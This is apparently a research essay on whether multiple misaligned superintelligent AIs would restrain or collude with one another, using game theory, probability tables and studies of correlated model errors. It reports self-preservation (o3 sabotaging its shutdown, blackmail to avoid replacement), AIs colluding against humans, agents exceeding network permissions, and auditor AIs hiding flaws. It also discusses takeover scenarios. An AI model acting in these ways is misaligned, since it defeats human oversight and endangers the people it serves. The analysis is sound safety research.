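# One superintelligent AI or many: would misaligned AIs constrain one another?

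## What do people mean by one superintelligent AI or many?

A superintelligent AI is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. Much of the older writing about the dangers of such a system describes a single AI that becomes more powerful than every rival, human or artificial, and from then on gets what it wants. Other writers expect several systems of similar power to be developed at around the same time, with none able to dominate alone. If the AIs in this second scenario want things that humans do not, they might obstruct each other's attempts to gain power, but they might also make a deal with each other that leaves humans out.

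In most of this literature, saying that an AI "wants" something means that it acts in ways that bring the thing about and changes its approach when something blocks it. This use of the word implies nothing about whether the AI is conscious.

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals they did not intend and would reject. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, expect human-level AI systems to be misaligned by default, since nobody yet knows how to give an AI the intended goals reliably. They treat misalignment as a matter of degree. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by forty percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by eighty percent. The owner therefore has a reason to switch off or retrain the first AI, and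 that AI has a reason to resist.

An AI can be misaligned without malice or malfunction if it competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learns to book flights from the past bookings of a user called Alice. Alice cares most about avoiding stopovers, but she also prefers cheap flights and dislikes flying at night. The assistant has to guess how much weight she puts on each feature. Weights of −1 for price, −5 for stopovers and −3 for night flying fit her past bookings, and so do weights of +1, −5 and +2. The assistant settles on the second set. It still avoids stopovers, but when it has a choice it books her expensive flights in the middle of the night.

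An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any final goal, such as resources, survival or freedom from interference. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says of a household robot, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes the general point that systems with different goals may independently come to behave alike, trying to stay in operation or obtain more resources, because these help with nearly anything. An AI's most basic resource is computing power, which it needs to run at all. More computing power lets it run more copies and reason for longer.

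Instrumental goals give multiple AIs both conflicting and shared interests. Two AIs with nothing else in common would compete for the same data centres, but both would prefer that humans not switch them off.

### One power or several

The usual word for a world under one power is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing else could thwart its plans.

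In this report, a single-AI world is one where one AI, or one tightly unified group of copies, has decisive power. A multi-AI world has several AIs of similar power, none of which can dominate alone. Many authors call these outcomes unipolar and multipolar. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. It adds that such a scenario might arise by itself or because people aim for it for safety reasons.

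The distinction between one AI and many is less sharp than it sounds. A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, can contain a wide variety of agents with their own ends, as a liberal state does. It can also form without conquest. All sufficiently advanced individuals would together make up a singleton if they came to hold the same basic values, or if they all adopted a moral code that told them to favour those who follow it and was prescriptive enough to coordinate their actions. Several AIs that struck a durable bargain and enforced it jointly could therefore amount to a single power. The number of AIs in the bargain might not matter much to the humans outside it.

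Bostrom thought intelligent life from Earth would probably form a singleton eventually, and he saw real advantages in a good one, which could end arms races and other contests that no participant can quit on its own. The hopeful view of multi-AI worlds starts from his worry about a bad one. He observed that when a single state goes wrong, the damage is limited because competitors overtake it, neighbours intervene, some of its people emigrate, and better ideas arrive from abroad. Under a bad singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket" and none of these limits operates.

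That argument is about human societies and applies to AIs only by analogy. The flourishing neighbour in Bostrom's example is a place where people can live, but a misaligned AI's neighbour may be another misaligned AI.

### Counting AIs

We need to know what counts as a separate AI before asking whether several would check one another. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and memory. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once.

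Suppose two people use the same AI assistant, one to book a flight to Lisbon and the other to book a flight to Oslo. The company trained one model, but two instances of it are now running, and the Lisbon instance does not have the goal of getting anyone to Oslo. If the two instances had to share one travel budget, they would compete for it, even though their weights are identical.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a harder case, set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a swarm of small, cheap agents that probe nearby networks. Months later the police arrive, because at least one of these AIs used a defence contractor's network without permission. Are the original agent and its copies one AI or eighteen? And is the other company's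 model part of the same agent, since it helped with the same job?

That paper counts agents by their goals. It defines an agent as any entity, or collection of entities, that acts to bring about one fairly coherent set of goals. Its example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets her way, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and the law does better to treat the pair as one agent.

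Arbel and colleagues are concerned with legal liability, but the rule matters just as much for the hope that AIs will police each other. If seventeen copies all want the same outcome and do not mind which of them achieves it, they give humans no more protection than one copy would.

It is hard to know in advance what copies of an AI will care about. Some goals refer to whoever holds them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might want the user to get help from any source, or it might want to be the one that helps. Its copies are partners in the first case and may be competitors in the second.

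Arbel and colleagues cite a little evidence on whether models treat their copies as carrying on for them. In July 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. The researchers then added a warning to the prompt that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown. Models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. The reasoning is that if a model resists more when no copies remain, it must count copies as in some way carrying on for it. This is weak support, because it rests on one sentence in a prompt. The same sentence makes the shutdown sound final and important, and a model with no attitude to its copies might respond to that alone.

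Behaviour does not always show whether two AI instances count as one agent or two, because they can act alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. An agent can also change as it works. It may get new weights, instructions and memories, and at some point it becomes unclear whether the agent that made a promise is still the one that has to keep it.

The arguments about mutual checks come out differently in three cases, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

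- Copies of one model. They share weights, so a flaw that training put into one is in all of them. Only their instructions and memories differ, and these may or may not be enough to set them against each other.
- Different models from similar training. Developers use overlapping data and much the same methods, so their models may go wrong in the same way, which is a correlated failure. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* cites tests in which the AI company Anthropic found blackmail or similar behaviour in every model it tried, other companies' models included, though with differences between vendors. A shared flaw is still some way short of a shared goal. Two models that would each resort to blackmail to avoid replacement are each looking after themselves.
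- AIs with unrelated goals. All they have in common is their instrumental goals. Here rivalry is easiest to imagine, and any cooperation has to come from bargaining, because there is no fellow feeling to draw on.

### Some game theory

Forecasting a world with a single AI mainly requires knowing the AI's goals and capabilities, while forecasting a world with many also requires knowing how they interact. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma.

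Imagine two AIs, A and B. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to keep a truce or to attack. A higher number means the outcome serves that AI's goals better.

| | B keeps the truce | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the truce | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A attacks | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the truce, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for A whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both attack and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept the truce.

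Mutual attack is the only equilibrium of this game, meaning the only set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Salib and Goldstein use a model of this kind for humans and AIs, and conclude that under present law each side's best strategy is to permanently disempower the other, even if the conflict would do enormous harm to both.

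If the two 5s in the payoffs become 2s, a truce becomes an equilibrium, because an AI that betrays a peaceful partner drops from 3 to 2. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because an AI that stops fighting while the other continues drops from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so the main obstacle to peace is a lack of trust. Salib and Goldstein argue that ordinary trade could move humans and AIs into a game like this, because war would forfeit all the later gains from trade.

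The table above does not include scores for humans, so a score of 3 for each AI could describe an orderly world in which the AIs leave people in peace, or one that two AIs have divided between themselves.

In a constant-sum game, whatever one player gains the others lose, so the players can't all gain by cooperating. If two AIs were playing such a game, humans would have little reason to fear a deal between them. Dividing a fixed stock of resources is constant-sum, but deciding whether to fight over it usually isn't, because fighting destroys some of it. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each side can expect an average of 40% of the original stock from war. Any peaceful split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both. The two sides in their example are humans and AIs, but the arithmetic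 would also hold for two AIs, and each AI could get even more if they also divided resources that humans now hold.

A bargain of this kind requires a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have good reason to expect its maker to keep even when breaking it would benefit the maker. People make such commitments every day through contracts, which courts can enforce. But Salib and Goldstein point out that if one side broke a contract not to destroy the other, the victim would no longer be around to sue.

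### The disputed claim

The claim that divides people is this: several misaligned AIs would leave humans safer than one, because each would stop the others.

The claim that misaligned AIs would constrain one another assumes that alignment has failed in every AI, so it is separate from the question of whether having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one is aligned. The claim is comparative, so it could be true even if humans fared badly among many misaligned AIs, as long as they would have fared worse under a single one. It also requires that humans fare better because the AIs restrain each other. If humans survived because the AIs found them useful trading partners, that would not support the claim.

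People often use the same name for a milder idea. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists "AI checks and balances" among its reasons for hope: people might use some AI systems to critique, supervise and even rewrite others, so that human interests win out even if no single system would be safe on its own. The post compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company and gets the candidates to evaluate one another, but still does the hiring. The disputed claim is stronger because it depends on what the AIs would do for their own reasons, after humans have lost the power to arrange anything.

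This is already a practical matter, even without superintelligence. Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5 can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents on one task. Arbel and colleagues note that most software engineers let an agent finish its work as it sees fit and step in only when they dislike the result, so often only other AI agents observe what an agent does along the way. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found one another, although the company had meant to keep them apart.

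## Does having many AIs make alignment easier or harder?

Suppose developers train ten powerful AIs, and each has a 90% chance of being aligned. Whether humans are safer with these ten than with just one depends on how many of the ten have to be aligned for things to go well.

Suppose there are ten AIs, each with a 0.9 chance of being aligned. A single misaligned AI might be enough to cause disaster, for example by releasing an engineered virus that the other nine can't contain. In that case, humans need all ten to be aligned. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that learning how one AI turned out gives no information about the others, the chance of this is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, compared with 0.9 if there were only one AI.

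If the majority gets its way instead, humans are safe when at least six of the ten AIs are aligned, which has a chance of 0.998. If one aligned AI could protect everybody from all the rest, humans would lose only when all ten were misaligned, which has a chance of one in ten billion.

Alignment methods might be much worse than this. If each AI has only a 0.3 chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are aligned is about 0.000006, and the chance that at least six are is 0.047. Both are lower than the 0.3 chance with a single AI. But if one aligned AI is enough, the chance of safety is 0.97.

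The same calculations show how reliable alignment methods have to be. For a 90% chance of safety overall, each AI needs about a 99% chance of being aligned if all ten must be, about 73% if at least six must be, and about 21% if one is enough. Two people could therefore agree about how hard alignment is but disagree about whether more AIs would help, because they disagree about what one misaligned AI could do.

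### When the AIs fail together

Independence is a strong assumption, because similar training can cause correlated failures. In the extreme case, either all ten AIs are aligned or none are. The chance of safety is then the same as with a single AI, 0.9 or 0.3, however many of the ten have to be aligned.

The truth could lie anywhere in between. In a rough middle case, there is a 50% chance that all ten AIs turn out the same way and a 50% chance that each turns out independently of the others.

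| Humans are safe if | Each AI 0.9: independent | coin toss | one fate | Each AI 0.3: independent | coin toss | one fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ten are aligned | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.000006 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| at least six are aligned | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.047 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| at least one is aligned | nearly 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.3 |

Correlation helps when all ten AIs must be aligned, because it makes it more likely that all ten will be. It does the most damage when alignment methods are poor but one aligned AI can keep everyone safe, which is the case hopeful people tend to have in mind. In that case, correlation lowers the chance of safety from 0.97 to 0.3.

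### What one bad AI could do

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably do better with many AIs than with one. In a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, they imagine that one AI in ten turns out aligned. A single AI would then have a 10% chance of being aligned, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be on the humans' side and could act as their advocates, perhaps as part of a wider coalition.

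This only works if having a tenth of the AIs aligned is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't say how large the "critical mass" of aligned AIs must be, and in a big population the outcome depends almost entirely on its size. If a thousand independent AIs each have a 10% chance of being aligned, the number of aligned ones will almost certainly fall between 70 and 130. Humans would then almost certainly be safe if they needed 50, but would almost certainly lose if they needed 200, in which case they would have done better to gamble on a single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned.

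The size of the critical mass depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example from computer security, in which an attacker and a defender both search the defender's system for flaws. If each finds one, they have probably found different flaws, so the attack succeeds. The defender is safe only after repairing nearly all of the flaws. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides invest a little, but defenders may catch up when both invest a lot. If attackers keep the advantage however much both sides invest, one misaligned AI could cause disaster for everyone, no matter how many aligned AIs there are. If defenders gain the advantage, a few aligned AIs might be able to protect people from a hostile majority.

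Timing matters too. In the simplest model that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer, the first AI to become powerful tries to disable every rival before any of them can resist. It succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the nearest rival is behind. Suppose an attack takes 30 units of time to prepare on average, the rival is 15 behind, and its defence takes 3. The rival is ready at 18 and usually survives. With a little random variation in all three times, the leader ends up alone in only about 0.3% of cases. If the rival is 60 behind and the attack takes 6, the leader practically always wins.

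Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it fairly likely that defences take longer to prepare than attacks, and fairly likely that the lag is longer than the attack. In their model, either condition is enough for the leader to win. The first of our ten AIs to arrive would then decide the outcome, and the other nine would never become rival powers. The chance that this first AI is aligned would be 0.9 or 0.3, the same as if it were the only one. The chance could be lower if the developers who hurry also skimp on alignment.

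### How alike will the AIs be?

People who expect advanced AIs to be much alike point mainly to cost. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies, and most other organisations will pay to use it instead of training their own. A rival company or government may insist on having its own AI, but it will copy what has already worked rather than risk an expensive training run on an untried method. Once developers use one AI to help build the next, the new one may also inherit the old one's faults.

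Military aircraft are a common analogy for rival developers converging on similar designs. In the First World War nearly all fighters were cloth-covered biplanes, whichever country flew them, and in the Second World War nearly all were metal monoplanes. The usual counterexample is the Manhattan Project, which developed two quite different atomic bombs, both of which worked, because nobody was sure beforehand which would. Developers who do not yet know how to align an AI may similarly try many different approaches.

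Researchers also disagree about which part of training matters most for an AI's goals. Companies can take one general model and train it further on different data for different jobs. Some researchers expect this later training to shape the AI's goals, in which case AIs built from the same model could differ in alignment. Others reply that later training mostly teaches a capable model which task to do, and that the model already has its goals by then. If they are right, a mix of aligned and misaligned AIs is unlikely, so there would seldom be an aligned AI to protect people from misaligned ones. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on whether the first advanced AI was aligned.

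Even if all ten AIs are misaligned, they might not share the same goal. Failed training could produce a different goal each time, or it could keep producing the same simple substitute for what the developers wanted. The sums above cover only the number of aligned AIs, but this difference matters a great deal for whether ten misaligned AIs would get along.

### What current models get wrong together

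Nobody can measure how often superintelligent AIs would be misaligned together, but researchers can measure how often current models make the same mistakes on tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

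Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because even unrelated models might choose the same tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to correct for this in a study of 38 models on ten sets of test questions. On their scale, 0 means that a pair of models shares no more errors than chance would produce, and 1 is the most they could share. Roughly speaking, they count two models as similar if compressing the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts together, rather than separately, saves a lot of space. The most similar pairs averaged 0.17 for shared errors, compared with 0.09 for the least similar.

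Both numbers are above chance and far below 1, but they probably understate the problem. The correction uses the other models' wrong answers as its baseline, so a mistake that nearly every model tends to make counts partly as chance, even though this is exactly the kind of mistake that would defeat a group of AIs.

One much higher figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now old, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect, and Spiro concludes that the three are practically a single forecaster with some noise added. I would not rely on this number, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always guessed close to 50% would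 have almost perfectly correlated errors.

The closest real counterpart to our ten AIs is a test of fifteen models on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. A majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, which is worse than the best single model at 90.5%, so voting often failed to select a correct answer that was available. An aligned AI among many might be similarly hard to pick out. It can save people only if it is strong enough to act alone or if they can tell which one it is.

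Work on computer code supports the same conclusion. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting improved results by less than half as much as it would have if failures had been independent, and no group of models beat the best single one. Combining programs from different models helped more than combining several from one model, while rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

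*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also finds that mixing models partly helps. It cites an experiment in which voting among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But it warns that buying from different companies is weak evidence of independence, because the companies build on common models and use the same tests. A mixed group also has to judge a program against a specification that none of its members wrote. In alignment, the specification corresponds to the developers' own idea of what they want, and if they ask for the wrong thing, even very different AIs may all supply it.

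Shared faults are a particular problem when people use AIs to check other AIs. Kim and colleagues had models grade one another's answers, and found that graders regularly marked wrong answers as right because they would have made the same mistakes. Each grader overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* argues that when all the agents in a group fail together, they confidently agree, which looks to a human supervisor like the system working well.

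Models may share gaps in their knowledge, such as about Colombian law, without sharing whatever makes an AI misaligned, so these tests apply to the ten AIs only by analogy. Still, they make the table's independent columns hard to believe, and they don't support the view that AIs from different companies must be either all aligned or all misaligned.

### When every AI serves its own user

All the calculations so far are based on the assumption that humans are safe if every AI is aligned. But an AI agent usually acts for one person or organisation, known as its principal. Even if each agent is aligned with its own principal, the agents can together produce an outcome that suits none of the principals.

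In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing booking AIs have learned to make phantom reservations to guarantee their users a table. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices to match the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, even though no AI has malfunctioned or disobeyed anyone.

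The best-known story of this kind ends much worse. Critch, an AI researcher, told it in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Several companies sell AI software that can run a business. It handles cash flow and staff, even quarrels between employees, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
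2. Firms that hold back fall behind their competitors, so nearly every industry automates, in some firms right up to the chief executive.
3. The most automated firms, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Together with factories that can make almost anything, they form a "production web" that can operate without any outside firm. Machines replace most of the remaining workers, who receive generous payoffs.
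4. The firms sell people a great wealth of cheap goods, which makes it hard to persuade a court that they are doing any harm. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims threaten human survival, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them.
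6. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Humans die out.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate and regulators who demand better reports. In the last version, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones, and most of the strict countries give in. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of which agents perform which steps. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Getting the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than getting one person to leave the group.

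By the same reasoning, correcting one AI or closing one company would not stop the production web, because competitors would take its place. Critch wants AIs that care about human survival, but also weaker competitive pressure and better ways for firms to cooperate.

One objection is that the AIs in the story do not seem aligned. An AI that served its shareholders would surely notice that they were running out of air. Critch describes the firms' real objectives as opaque networks of parameters left over from early training in productive business practices, which sounds like ordinary misalignment repeated in many firms.

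Critics also doubt that looking after people would put a firm at much of a competitive disadvantage. Suppose all firms earn the same returns, but most reinvest 99% of their income while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on humans. By the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, this firm has grown about 6,900-fold, so its size relative to theirs has fallen by less than a third.

A defender of the story can answer that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. At first, a board meets often with its automated chief executive and corrects its mistakes. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to proceed without them. The AI warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, but complies. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but none wants to do so alone. I find this convincing as an account of how people might gradually give up control.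 I find it much less convincing as an account of how well-aligned AIs could kill everyone, because at some point each AI would have to ignore that its own principal was in danger of suffocating.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways groups of AIs can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but get in each other's way. Conflict arises because agents want different things. In collusion, agents cooperate at other people's expense.

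Miscoordination, conflict and collusion could all occur in an example from *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025). AI agents representing a charity, two national governments and a logistics company have to arrange the delivery of medical aid after an earthquake. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep its costs down. The agents would miscoordinate if two of them sent planes to the same small airstrip at the same hour. The governments' agents would be in conflict if they held up a shipment while they argued over whose citizens should get it. Two agents would be colluding if they secretly agreed to overcharge the charity.

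In one of the larger examples in Critch's post, two countries each set up a system that retaliates automatically against any attack, and a malfunction in one system starts a war that kills everyone. In another, a faster version of the production web, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories and agree to divide the planet into three sectors to avoid fighting. Their agreement resolves the conflict between them but does not help the humans who live in the sectors.

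So no single improvement makes groups of AIs safe. Agents that communicate better will send fewer planes to the same airstrip, but they will also collude more easily to overcharge the charity. Some collusion doesn't require communication. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging any messages about it.

Hammond and colleagues list seven further headings, including unequal information, problems of commitment and trust, and selection pressures. The production web would belong under selection pressures, because competition determines which firms survive and nobody has to choose the result.

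### Should alignment be about groups?

Several recent papers conclude that researchers should try to align groups and institutions as well as individual AIs. Carichon and colleagues propose a standard called holistic alignment. An AI meets it if its objectives fit those of other agents well enough to get the work done, and if it respects users' differing preferences and values and protects human well-being. They admit that there may be no solution that satisfies everyone, as the earthquake case suggests, and they call for simulations that test how AIs behave in groups.

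Trivedi and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train and test AIs. A model learns from a fixed collection of text, then from a fixed reward system, and then takes tests that do not respond to it. Once the model is in use, people, institutions and other AIs change their behaviour because of it. The booking AIs could have scored perfectly on a test where restaurants never overbook. The researchers want tests with opponents that adapt, and want developers to treat rules and institutions as part of the design. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Evans and colleagues call for a move from aligning an AI with one user to "institutional alignment".

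These position papers do more to show that the problem is possible than to show how large it would be. A good reply to them is that if an AI is aligned with its principal, the principal can ask it for help with coordination. The automated chief executives in Critch's story could explain to their boards where the competition was heading, then work out an agreement with rival firms and help monitor it. They might also have reason to make themselves better at cooperating, if they thought other AIs would do the same. On this view, aligning each AI with its own user is the hard part, and people could leave much of the rest to the AIs.

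The reply assumes that the principals ask in time. In a fast-moving war, they may have already handed their decisions to AIs and may be afraid to take them back while the enemy's AIs are still fighting. Competition law may also forbid rival companies from agreeing to slow down, whatever their reasons. And an AI's help does not change what its principal wants. After the earthquake, if a government puts its own citizens first, an AI perfectly aligned with that government will bargain as hard as it can for those citizens.

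## Why might misaligned AIs hold one another in check?

Developers trying to align an AI must give it one of a small set of goals, and if they fail, it could end up with almost any other goal. Suppose one AI's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible and another's is to compose as much music as possible. Neither cares about humans or about the other's goal. Both need computers and electricity, so a data centre used for proofs is unavailable for composing music.

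### Rivals for the same resources

If either the theorem AI or the music AI gained decisive power, the other would lose nearly everything, and so would humans. Each AI therefore has a reason to watch the other and sabotage any bid for power. Humans might be safe between them, as a small country can be safe between two large ones because neither can risk letting the other annex it.

A simple example shows the balance-of-power argument at its strongest. Suppose a theorem AI and a music AI each control 45% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 10%. The side with more resources wins any war without losing anything and takes everything the loser had. If the two AIs attack the humans and split the proceeds evenly, each gains 5%. If the theorem AI instead joins the humans against the music AI, they gain 45% between them. The theorem AI could give the humans a third of that and still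 gain 30%. Neither AI can beat the other without the humans, even though they are the weakest party.

The result depends heavily on the starting numbers. Suppose instead that humans control 90% of resources and each AI controls 5%, but the AIs are such good strategists that together they could defeat the humans. The AIs could then divide the humans' 90% by allying with each other, but an AI that allied with the humans against the other AI would have only that AI's 5% to share with them. This may be closer to how things would start, since people and their institutions own nearly everything today. And if one AI controls 60%, the other AI and the humans can't stop it even together.

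The argument also looks stronger than it is because it assumes that war uses no resources. Fighting a superintelligent rival would presumably take far more resources than fighting humans, so an AI might prefer to fight humans even though it would gain less by winning.

A defender of the argument can reply that an alliance between the AIs would not last. If the two AIs want to use the world in different ways, each has to worry that the other will one day be strong enough to get rid of it, and helping a rival take resources from humans would make that happen sooner. This gives each AI a good reason to hesitate, but the alliance would only have to last until humans had lost.

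The argument also depends on the AIs having different, large-scale goals. An AI that wanted only to run one small greenhouse would have little reason to stop anyone else from taking over the world, as long as they left the greenhouse alone. There might also be no rivalry between copies of one model, or between AIs whose training failed in ways that gave them the same goal.

### Alliances that include humans

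Neither AI discussed so far cares about people at all, but training might partly succeed. For example, two AIs might both want humanity to survive, but one might want to remove people's capacity for pleasure and the other might want to flood everyone with pleasure. Both would be misaligned, but if they had to compromise, they might well agree to keep people alive and leave their experience of pleasure unchanged.

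Two AIs that partly share human goals would have more to offer each other than to offer an AI with no use for people. Such AIs might therefore form an alliance around the human goals they share, and humans could join it. The remaining AIs might ally in response, but they would have little in common except having the same opponents.

People who argue that misaligned AIs would hold one another in check often draw an analogy to the Second World War. The British and American governments answered to voters and shared many aims, so they had reason to trust each other. Germany and Japan were allies out of convenience and might well have fought each other if they had won.

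The comparison leaves out the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and later did much of the fighting that defeated it. The winning alliance was therefore partly one of convenience too, and it broke up soon after the war. If alliances don't require shared values, humans might get help from an AI that doesn't share theirs, but two such AIs might also ally against humans.

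The compromise about pleasure worked out well because the two AIs had opposite faults. If both had wanted to remove people's capacity for pleasure, they would have had nothing to bargain over. The more the faults of partly aligned AIs overlap, therefore, the less protection the group can give, and current models from different companies share more mistakes than they would by chance. The partly aligned side also has to win, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open how large a critical mass that would take.

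A less demanding version of the argument starts with two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a personal AI. It requires only that Alice's AI care more about what Alice wants than about what Bob's AI wants, even if it is not well aligned with her. A dispute would then more naturally set Alice and her AI against Bob and his than the two AIs against the two humans. Ordinary disagreements between people would help keep their AIs from joining forces. But if alignment methods fail badly enough, Alice's AI would care no more about Alice than about Bob.

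Both versions assume that alignment has partly worked, so they support a weaker claim than the disputed one. If every AI is wholly misaligned, humans can only be allies of convenience, and such allies need to keep some power of their own. During the Spanish conquest of Mexico, the conquistadors fought among themselves and relied on native allies who greatly outnumbered them, yet Spain ended up ruling its allies as well as its enemies. People might similarly follow their own country's misaligned AI because they feared another country's more, and then be unable to get rid of it.

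### The fear of informers

An officer who wants to overthrow a dictator usually needs help from other officers, and any officer he approaches might report him. The dictator will probably reward the informer and execute the plotter. As a result, many officers who would be glad to see the dictator gone never tell anyone.

AIs planning to take power from humans might have the same problem. Each AI they approached could inform on them, and humans might shut down every AI in the plot except the informer. An AI thinking of joining would have to consider whether another AI was about to inform on the others, and it might decide to do so first.

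An AI would also have less reason to rebel if it could lawfully earn money and spend it on its own goals, because joining a plot would put those earnings at risk. An AI that expected to be retrained next week would have much less to lose.

In the analogy with coups, the dictator understands the informer's report, has loyal troops to act on it, and can protect the informer afterwards. Humans would need to be in a similar position for the analogy to hold. A report about a plot between superintelligent AIs might be too technical for anyone to judge, or the informer might have invented it to get rid of a rival. Humans would also have to offer a reward that a misaligned AI wanted and could expect to receive. An AI would have little reason to inform on its fellow plotters if it believed that humans would retrain it next.

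Even dictators with many informers often lose power eventually, so fear of informers may only delay a plot. The delay would still help if people used it to learn how to align AIs, but much less if they used it to make the AIs stronger.

### AIs that look for one another's mistakes

Humans could also give some AIs the job of catching others. Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, gives an example from computer security. An AI with unintended goals might find a software flaw and not report it, because the flaw could be useful later, once the AI has found a few more. But if developers train a different AI purely to find and repair such flaws, reporting one earns that AI more reward in training than almost anything else it could do. If several such AIs must each find flaws that the others have missed, hiding a flaw becomes even less attractive, because another AI may report it first.

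The same idea could apply to auditing. An AI that answers questions may learn to give whatever answers people rate highly, including misleading ones. Developers could reward a second AI for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. The two AIs would then have different incentives even if they came from the same company. Karnofsky also suggests using several kinds of AI, some deliberately limited. A powerful AI would have to deceive the weaker AIs as well as the humans, and the weaker AIs would differ in what they were likely to notice.

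He acknowledges several ways this could fail. The auditors might have ambitious goals of their own, which they might best pursue by reporting small problems while hiding the most important ones. Humans may also be unable to tell which AI is right, just as an eight-year-old may be unable to settle a dispute in which one adult accuses another of lying and the other denies it. A system of checks that works for AIs of roughly human ability could also stop working, without anyone noticing, once the AIs became much more capable and reasoned in ways that people could not follow.

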